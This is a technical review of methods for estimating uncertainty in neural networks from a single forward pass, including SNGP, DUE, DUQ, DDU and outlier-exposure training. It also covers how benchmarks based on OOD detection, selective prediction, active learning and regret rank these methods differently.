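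In one example, each input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Apart from rare random errors, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so the best classifier ignores x₂. If the classifier's only feature is x₁, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same feature value. A Gaussian process on that feature, given a noise-free observation at (1, 0), therefore has zero variance at (1, 1000), although x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from its mean.

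Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether an extreme value matters.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can encourage feature collapse. Deep kernel learning jointly trains a network and a Gaussian process that takes the network's features as input. The loss contains the logarithm of the determinant of K + σ²I, where K holds the kernel values between training examples and σ² is the noise variance. For two examples with kernel value k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k². It falls from 1.21 to 0.21 as k rises from 0 to 1, so training can lower the loss by moving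 features closer together. In a test with two classes clustered in the plane, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region was mapped to the same place as one of the classes.

Two versions of deep kernel learning, trained on CIFAR-10 without constraints against feature collapse, detected images of house numbers as out-of-distribution with AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876. With the constraints, both reached about 0.96. Accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, so it was a poor indicator of the problem. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the constraints because the constrained versions also used a different kind of network.

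### SNGP step by step

One way to prevent collapse is to make the earlier layers roughly preserve distances. Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) does this in a residual network, where each block outputs its input x plus a correction g(x).

Suppose the correction can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor α, which is below 1. It can then cancel at most a share α of the distance between them. After B blocks, the distance between the features h(x) and h(x′) satisfies

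(1 − α)ᴮ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴮ ‖x − x′‖

This is a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from getting identical features, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The method has five steps:

1. After each training step, estimate the spectral norm of every weight matrix in the blocks, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit, scale the matrix down to the limit. With a norm of 2 and a limit of 0.9, every weight shrinks to 45 per cent of its value.
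2. Convert the features h into D random features, Φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b), where W and b hold random numbers that stay fixed. The product Φ(h)ᵀΦ(h′) is close to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the squared-exponential kernel. A linear layer on the random features therefore approximates a Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 of them.
3. Train the weights β of this linear layer together with the rest of the network.
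4. During the last pass through the training data, use the Laplace approximation to compute a covariance matrix C for each class's weights. Its inverse is I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives the class for training example i.
5. For a new input, compute each logit, Φᵀβ, and its variance, ΦᵀCΦ. Draw several sets of logits from the resulting bell curves, apply the softmax to each, and average the probabilities. This takes only one pass through the earlier layers.

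Suppose 100 training examples share the same features, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5 for some class. If the random features reproduce the kernel exactly, the variance of that class's logit is as follows.

| Distance from the training features | Variance of the logit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

The logits also return to zero as the distance grows, so the averaged probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

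### How well SNGP works

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images are test images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The detection score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and the chance level depends on the mix of inputs.

| Measure | Ordinary network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
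| ECE, ordinary images | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| ECE, corrupted images | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Detection of house numbers | 0.781 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| Detection of CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.835 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| Milliseconds per image | 3.9 | 6.3 | 38.1 |

The method needs both parts. On corrupted images, spectral normalisation alone gave an ECE of 0.178 and the Gaussian process alone gave 0.175, both worse than the ordinary network's.

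SNGP also did well on text. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 services, then mixed in requests that belonged to none of them. SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting the added requests from 0.897 to 0.969.

Other groups found smaller gains or none. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) reran SNGP on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.940 for detecting house numbers, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measured 0.940 for SNGP and 0.944 for an ordinary network. Their SNGP network was better than the ordinary one at detecting CIFAR-100 pictures (0.911 against 0.894). But when the networks were trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP was worse at detecting pictures from Tiny ImageNet (0.789 against 0.815).

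The theory also gives only weak guarantees. With α at 0.5 and 12 blocks, the bounds allow the network to shrink a distance to 0.0002 of its original size or stretch it 130-fold. The lower bound requires α to be below 1, but a limit that low can reduce accuracy, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 3. They also found that batch normalisation layers in ordinary trained networks could stretch distances up to about 12-fold, and they note that the steps that reduce an image's resolution violate the condition.

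Even a network that met the condition would only preserve distances between inputs, which for images are usually distances between pixel values. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually lead to features that reflect meaning, but the bounds do not require this.

SNGP's variance can also disappear where there are no data, because the output layer has a fixed number of weights per class and a large enough training set determines all of them. In a regression test with a gap between two groups of examples, SNGP's uncertainty band was wide in the gap after training on 1,000 examples, but as narrow there as at the data after training on a million examples from the same source.

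DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, avoids this by summarising the training set with a few adjustable reference points in feature space. Its uncertainty band stayed wide in the gap even with a million examples. On CIFAR-10 it needed only ten reference points and took about 3 per cent longer to train than an ordinary network. It distinguished house-number images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.967 for an ensemble of five networks. Spectral normalisation is still used for this purpose. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies it to Gaussian processes that predict several quantities at once.

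### Distance to a class centre

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from the 2020 paper that introduced feature collapse, replaces the softmax with distances. Each class c has a centroid, which is a point in feature space, and a score

K_c = exp(−d_c² / (2σ²))

Here d_c² is the average squared difference between the centroid and the input's features after a class-specific linear transformation. The constant σ sets the length scale. When σ is 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.005 gives a score of 0.78, and one of 0.1 gives 0.007. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and its uncertainty is high when that score is low. The scores need not add up to one, so a classifier of cats and dogs can give a bird low scores for both.

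DUQ discourages collapse with a penalty on the slope of the summed scores with respect to the input. The penalty is zero when the slope has a length of 1, so it acts on networks that respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.906 and an ensemble of five had 0.933. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the penalty works. At each input it constrains the slope in only one direction, so collapse in the other directions should still be possible.

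The penalty slows DUQ's training. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds, compared with 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for an ensemble of five. When making predictions, DUQ was only 25 per cent slower than an ordinary network.

It is also hard to train with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to work on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the penalty and the settings were tuned carefully. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead uses a network that satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition by construction.

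### Density in feature space

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the softmax. A developer trains a residual network with spectral normalisation as usual, then passes the training data through it once more to fit a Gaussian to each class's features. A low total density under these Gaussians signals that a new input is unfamiliar and its predicted probabilities are unreliable. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

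DDU needs no unfamiliar examples and makes each prediction in one pass, but it has to store a covariance matrix for each class. With 640 features, each matrix contains about 205,000 distinct numbers.

| Unfamiliar pictures, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of five, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
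| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |

In the table, DDU's AUROCs are close to the ensemble's, and DDU requires a fraction of the computation. It did much worse on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar pictures that is difficult for ImageNet classifiers, where its AUROC was 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. Entropy was at chance with both networks. DDU's AUROC was only 0.517 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections or spectral normalisation.

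Separating unfamiliar from ambiguous inputs helps when choosing new training examples. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool with 60 ambiguous handwritten digits for every clear one and used each method to choose which to label. Selecting by softmax entropy kept picking ambiguous digits, and the network never exceeded about 50 per cent accuracy. DDU reached 70 per cent with 240 labelled digits. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also uses feature density, but in an evidential network, to correct weaknesses in the standard evidential method.

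### Density uncertainty layers

Park and Blei build density into every layer. Each layer adds random noise to its output, with variance

γE(h) + β, where E(h) = ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h

Here h is the layer's input, and Σ is the covariance of a Gaussian that the developer fits to such inputs during training. Training also sets γ and β. With γ at 0.01 and β at 0.001, the noise variance is 0.011 for an input with an energy E of 1 and 0.501 for an input with an energy of 50. Predictions come from several passes with different random noise.

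The full version needs an extra matrix multiplication per layer, which takes about as much computation as the layer itself. A version that needs less computation replaces the bell curve with a mixture of simpler ones. The mixture can have as few components as about 1 per cent of the layer's width with little loss in performance.

Park and Blei report that their method gives better uncertainty estimates than earlier Bayesian methods on standard regression and CIFAR tests. However, each layer meets their density criterion only for its own input. For the whole network, they prove a lower bound on the variance in terms of the layers' average total energy.

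Centring each layer's bell curve on zero may result in too little added noise for unfamiliar inputs in later layers. Kang and colleagues found that such inputs often produce smaller features there. Halving every feature cuts the energy to a quarter, so the added noise would shrink unless the features also pointed in an unusual direction. DDU does not have this problem, because its curves are centred on the class averages and smaller features lie further from them.

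### Training for low confidence on noise

Adding outliers to the training data requires no new architecture. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU classifiers become overconfident far from the origin, tested this with a loss of the form

average log loss on training images + λ · average log confidence on outliers

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The outliers were noise images, which made up half of every training batch. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half were uniform noise. The researchers blurred all of them and restored their contrast.

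A network can learn to have low confidence on these images but remain overconfident on slightly different ones. Hein and colleagues therefore developed a stricter version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). For each noise image, ACET takes 40 steps to search for the small change that raises confidence most, then trains the network to be uncertain about the changed image. The table gives average confidences for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the lowest possible confidence is 0.100.

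| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

ACET removed overconfidence on noise without increasing the test error, and it lowered confidence on house numbers, which were not used in training. It had no effect on CIFAR-100 pictures, which are much more like the training images. Similarly, for a classifier of handwritten digits, ACET lowered confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752.

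The network therefore learns to be uncertain about inputs that resemble the chosen outliers in ways it can detect. Training on noise does not teach it to be uncertain about a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object. The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. Hein and colleagues still reached 99.9 per cent confidence on noise, although they had to multiply the pixel values by a median of 45.3 instead of 8.1.

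### Better outliers

Outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, uses real pictures instead of noise. It trains the network to have low confidence on pictures from a separate collection. The developer needs a suitable collection and has to guess which kinds of unfamiliar picture will appear in use.

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) generates outliers from the training images. The method compresses each image into a code of 256 numbers. It then uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to divide the space of codes into cells, one per image. It selects pairs of neighbouring cells whose codes point in very different directions, blends the two codes, and turns the blend into a picture with features of both images. The network is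 trained to assign equal probability to every class for these pictures.

The table compares average confidences in Tang and colleagues' own tests, again for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.842 | 0.822 | 0.558 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.648 |
| Noise | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.101 | 0.162 |
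| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.989 | 0.100 | 0.912 | 0.264 |
| Error rate on CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

ACET barely lowered confidence on house numbers here, whereas Hein and colleagues had measured a fall to 0.263. The benefit on inputs unlike the training outliers can evidently depend on details of the set-up. Outlier exposure helped most with plain noise but left the network vulnerable to altered noise, which ACET is designed to handle.

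The optimal-transport method did best on CIFAR-100 pictures, probably because its outliers are closer to real photographs. Even so, a detector based on its confidence that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary pictures would also accept 63 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the method raised average confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.563 to 0.619. The error rates Tang and colleagues report rose from 5.8 to 7.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 23.0 to 27.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9 to 26.4 per cent on ImageNet, although they describe accuracy as unharmed.

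### Pseudo-inputs for regression

Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) apply a similar idea to networks that predict a mean and a variance, in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the part of the network that predicts the mean.
2. Estimate the density of the training inputs.
3. Start from training inputs and move them step by step towards lower density, which produces pseudo-inputs just outside the data.
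4. Train the variance on the real data, and at the pseudo-inputs push it towards a level chosen in advance.

Pseudo-inputs have no correct answers, so earlier methods that used them to train the mean and variance together could make the predicted mean less accurate. Training the mean first avoids this. Without pseudo-inputs, the variance in a simple test settled at an arbitrary level outside the data. Adding pseudo-inputs close to the data was enough to bring it to the chosen level both there and farther away.

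The method depends on a good density estimate, which is hard to get for images. The designer also chooses the level of uncertainty far from the data. In the test, Segonne and colleagues set it to the highest noise level in the data, but predictions far from the data can have much larger errors than that.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) argues that methods based on distance or density can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still predict errors poorly. The paper calls this poor calibration, but it uses AUROC to measure whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than correct ones. It does not compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, because most of these methods do not express their uncertainty as a probability.

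The tests used CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and scenes from a driving simulator in which the networks had to label every pixel. The networks were trained on midday scenes and tested on scenes with a lower sun and heavier rain.

| Uncertainty measure | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
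| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed | training failed |
| DDU, density only | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

In the driving test, DDU's density was slightly worse than chance. Unusual inputs are not always difficult. A truck in light rain may have unusual features and still be easy to recognise, while a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog may have ordinary features. Postels and colleagues also found that stronger constraints against feature collapse did not reliably improve the ranking of errors. They suspect this is because the constraints preserve distances between pixel values.

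The objection applies much less to SNGP, whose uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy, although the two performed almost equally in the driving test. Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on corrupted images, where it was clearly better calibrated than an ordinary network. Postels and colleagues wrongly state that Liu and colleagues tested its calibration only on data like the training data.

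DDU's design offers a partial answer, because it uses density only to judge whether an input is familiar and uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that a single mixture of bell curves, one per class, generally cannot give both the best density and the best class probabilities. Hofman and colleagues' 2026 software library also keeps the measures separate, using density for epistemic uncertainty and entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Postels and colleagues tested density alone, so their result does not show how well the two measures work together. But softmax entropy also ranked errors less well than an ensemble did on the corrupted pictures, so adding it would not necessarily close the gap.

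A medical test of DUE gives more favourable evidence. Van Amersfoort and colleagues predicted how individual children would respond to an early-childhood programme, using about 750 cases and a deliberate shift between the training and test data. The typical error was 1.63 when they referred a random half of the cases to an expert and predicted the rest, but 1.05 when they referred the most uncertain half instead. With an ensemble of five, the same change reduced the error from 1.74 to 1.19. Each case was a short list of recorded characteristics, for which distance is easier to interpret than for pixels.

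Developers can combine ensembles with distance-aware networks. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proposes using SNGP networks as the members of an ensemble, which adds disagreement between models to each network's own response to distance from the training data. Like any ensemble, this requires training and running several networks.

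## How uncertainty measures are tested, and why the tests disagree

A label shows whether a prediction was right, but not how uncertain the network should have been. Epistemic uncertainty is especially hard to check because it depends on what the training data left undetermined. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues point out in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) that nobody can observe the true uncertainty, so researchers rely on substitutes. They usually test how well a measure performs on a particular task, but a measure that does well on one task can do badly on another.

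### Three common tasks

One common task is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline flags the inputs on which the classifier's confidence is lowest. It works with any trained classifier and needs no extra computation, so a method that needs more has to beat it to be worthwhile. OpenOOD makes results comparable by fixing which image datasets count as near or far OOD data.

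In selective prediction, the network answers the inputs with the lowest uncertainty and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is its average loss on those inputs. Suppose a classifier labels five scans, listed here from least to most uncertain.

| Scans accepted | Coverage | Last scan added | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | correct | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | correct | 0 |
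| 3 | 60% | wrong | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | correct | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 0.40 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it is the average of the last column, 0.197. A perfect ordering, with both errors at the end, would have an area of 0.13, and a random ordering would average 0.40. Researchers often rescale the area so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random, which gives 0.25 here. Without rescaling, a more accurate network can score better even if its uncertainty is useless.

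In active learning, an uncertainty measure is used to choose which inputs a person should label next. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. In each of nine rounds, they added the 1,000 pictures with the highest uncertainty and retrained the network. The score is the average accuracy over the rounds. An ordinary network trained on randomly chosen pictures scored 0.776, and a deep ensemble trained on pictures chosen by mutual information scored 0.831. Part of that gain comes from averaging the ensemble's five networks, which raises accuracy however the pictures are chosen.

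### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, variational inference, and last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Unrelated test data |
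|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Rotated or moved digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 kinds of distortion at 5 strengths | House numbers |
| ImageNet | The same distortions | None |
| Newsgroup posts on 10 topics | Posts on 10 other topics | General text |
| 37 million online advertisements | Categories replaced at random | None |

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling kept the expected calibration error (ECE) low on ordinary and slightly distorted images, but the error rose steeply as the distortion grew. On the shifted advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than leaving the network unscaled. Good calibration on ordinary data therefore did not usually carry over to shifted data.

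Suppose, for example, that a network has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.95 on ordinary pictures. If a distortion lowers its accuracy to 0.60 but its confidence only to 0.80, it is overconfident by 0.20. This overconfidence can't be detected from the ordinary pictures used to fit the temperature.

Ensembles did best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although accuracy and calibration kept improving slightly up to 50 networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

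Results on handwritten digits were misleading. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. But Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to make the method work at all on ImageNet or text. The tests on CIFAR-10 also disagreed. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of any method on house numbers, which is desirable, but it was worse calibrated than ensembles and dropout on distorted pictures.

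The networks in this benchmark are old, but Lehmann and colleagues also found, in a 2026 test with simulated clouds, that calibration on clear images was a poor predictor of calibration under shift.

### Two estimates with nearly one ranking

Later benchmarks also tested whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) evaluated nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet, omitting DUQ there because of memory and stability problems. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions for each input, and the entropy formula splits the total uncertainty of those predictions into average entropy and mutual information.

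The rank correlation between mutual information and average entropy is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On ImageNet, it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A developer who used mutual information to find inputs that the network had not learned about would therefore mostly find the inputs with high average entropy.

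Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic estimates, and estimated that this effect produces a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the decomposition formulas fail in practice.

They also ranked the methods on separate tasks. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's when telling wrong predictions from correct ones. For nearly all methods, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The methods differed much more at detecting mildly corrupted pictures. The best detector used the Mahalanobis distance between features, but it was the only method the researchers had trained on corruptions of exactly that strength, and its lead disappeared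 at the next strength up.

The Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to human disagreement, which is useful for separating ignorance from noise. Its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. Two unrelated methods may therefore estimate ignorance and noise better than two parts of one formula.

The results for evidential networks depend heavily on how they are scored. In this benchmark, they were clearly better than an ordinary network at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones, but they lost that advantage when the score was accuracy on accepted inputs, because they made more errors overall. Hofman and colleagues used a similar score in the benchmark for their *probly* library, so evidential networks may have scored low there more because they were less accurate than because they ranked their errors poorly.

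The *probly* benchmark also shows that whether a method is worth its extra computation depends on the task. On ImageNet, an ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles and several other methods were clearly better at detecting far OOD images.

### Regret

None of these tasks measures epistemic uncertainty directly. Paplhám and colleagues propose a more direct target called regret, which is a predictor's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. The best possible predictor outputs the true probabilities, so any loss it has comes from chance. The table gives the log loss for two pictures.

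| Picture | True probability of cat | Predicted probability of cat | Unavoidable loss | Regret | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The ambiguous picture has the higher total risk, so a system designed to minimize errors should refuse it first. A system designed to find the network's shortcomings should pick the clear picture instead, because a better network could classify it with certainty.

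Regret is closely related to the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty. If one of several equally plausible models is true, the mutual information equals the expected log-loss regret of their average prediction. In regression with squared error, the expected regret equals the variance of the models' means.

The regret depends on the loss. If the true probability of cat is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under the log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. It is zero under a loss that depends only on the chosen class, because the network still chooses cat.

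An ordinary test set has one label per picture, which is not enough to calculate regret. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used collections in which many people had labelled each picture. One, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. If 45 of 50 people choose cat, the true probability of cat is taken to be 0.9. The share of votes is a reasonable substitute for the true probability, but it partly measures how well people recognise objects in tiny pictures.

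### Fourteen methods, four rankings

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on the three common tasks and on regret. The table shows five of the methods on CIFAR-10, with each method's rank among the fourteen in brackets. The last two columns are rescaled areas under the log loss, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one.

| Method | Near OOD detection, AUROC | Active learning, accuracy | Selective prediction | Regret |
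|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) | 0.495 (7) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.673 (13) | 0.479 (5) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) | 0.058 (1) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) | 0.288 (2) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.731 (10) | 0.481 (6) | 0.370 (3) |

DDU ranked second at detecting unfamiliar pictures but second to last at choosing which pictures to label, where it did worse than random choice with an ordinary network. SNGP ranked third on regret but twelfth at near-OOD detection.

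The evidential network ranked first on regret only after rescaling, which removes the overall level of regret and keeps only the ordering. Without rescaling, it had the worst area of all fourteen methods, 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. It was good at identifying which of its predictions had the most regret, but their overall regret was high. Under the Brier score, it also fell to thirteenth at ordering regret.

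The next table shows how closely the rankings of the methods agree, again as rank correlations. The middle column gives the median over other image collections, such as plankton and tree species, excluding three where the regret ranking was unstable. The last column covers estimating people's apparent age from photographs.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10 | Other image collections | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
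| Regret and OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two runs of the regret test | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a moderate positive or negative relationship. But the regret rankings from repeated runs agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the rankings from OOD detection or active learning, so random variation in training does not explain the disagreement.

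Selective prediction agreed with regret because the pictures were usually in a similar order whether ranked by these networks' risk or by their regret. The agreement can disappear when networks learn from the full set of human labels and most of the remaining risk comes from real ambiguity. Under those conditions, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25 on one collection of tree pictures.

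The repeated labels also weaken the argument that highly correlated estimates must be faulty. On CIFAR-10, the unavoidable loss and the regret themselves had a rank correlation of 0.87. In the other collections it ranged from −0.16 to 0.68, depending on the pictures and the training labels. The evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, yet that network was the best at ordering its own regret under the log loss. Mucsányi and colleagues' limit of 0.45 may be too low because they used the networks' own epistemic estimates, whose errors would reduce the correlation.

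Paplhám and colleagues offer a better test of whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. They prove that a system with limits on both risk and regret should refuse inputs according to a weighted sum of unavoidable loss and regret. If a method's two estimates contain different information, combining them with well-chosen weights should bring it closer to the best possible result. On the two datasets where risk and regret differed most clearly, compared with using the best single estimate, the best weights reduced the typical method's distance from the best possible result by only 4 and 9 per cent. The methods therefore appear to separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly, though a high correlation between the estimates does not prove this on its own.

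### Why the best scores differ

The tasks would disagree even if every quantity were known exactly, because each has a different best score.

| Task | Best possible score for an input |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | The expected loss of the current prediction |
| Regret | That loss minus the unavoidable loss |
| OOD detection | The density of OOD inputs there divided by the density of ordinary inputs |
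| Active learning, one label at a time | The expected fall in error everywhere after labelling it and retraining |

Suppose one type of scan makes up 1 per cent of ordinary scans and 10 per cent of OOD scans, so its density ratio is 10. Another makes up 10 per cent of ordinary scans and 5 per cent of OOD scans, so its ratio is 0.5. A detector that flags the first type before the second catches more OOD scans per false alarm. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, implies that no ordering does better than ranking scans by density ratio, highest first.

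The ratio contains no labels, predictions or losses. The detector should therefore flag the first type of scan even if the classifier diagnoses it perfectly, and using a classifier trained for a different diagnosis would not change the ratio. More training data can reduce regret towards zero, but it does not change the ratio either. The ratio does change if a different OOD collection is chosen, even though the network is the same.

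Active learning rewards choosing inputs whose labels improve predictions on other inputs, which regret does not measure. A rare picture can have high regret even though labelling it may help with almost nothing else. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which pictures to label. On most of the image collections, this did about as well as random choice or worse. It helped on the face photographs, but even there, choosing by ordinary scores such as entropy generally worked better.

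Their simplest demonstration is a regression problem with one input and a known true function. The function oscillates quickly in one region, a second region has few training examples, and a third has a lot of noise. They used each task's best score to select a fifth of the inputs. The sets selected for selective prediction and for regret overlapped by 26 per cent, measured as the share of inputs in either set that were in both. The set for selective prediction overlapped by at most 1 per cent with the set for OOD detection or the set for active learning.

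### Tests with a known truth

Regret compares the network with one true answer, so it can be low by luck. If a network is certain and happens to be right in a region without training data, its regret there is zero, although the data don't justify its certainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues therefore average the regret over every function that is plausible given the training data (*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, 2026).

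Suppose two functions are equally plausible, with values of 8 and 12 at some input. The best prediction is 10, and the variance between the functions is 4. If a network predicts 13, its expected squared error, leaving out noise, is the average of 25 and 1, which is 13. The variance accounts for 4 of this, and the network's distance from the best prediction accounts for the other 9. If the true value is 12, the regret is only 1.

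Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the answers from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate the correct uncertainty. They tested 17 methods on 312 regression tasks, which varied in the type of function, the noise and how the training examples covered the inputs.

The rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest, one of them a version of SNGP. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the full target. In the example, a method could at best report the 4 but not the 9.

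According to Paplhám and colleagues, Jiménez and colleagues (2026) found a similar omission when they retrained models on many datasets from a known artificial process. The usual uncertainty estimates captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their bias, which is the error they all share.

Wizgall and colleagues are also less critical of correlated estimates. In their tasks, the correct aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of plausible functions were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. The two estimates from an ordinary ensemble had a slightly lower correlation of 0.36, but those from one method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00.

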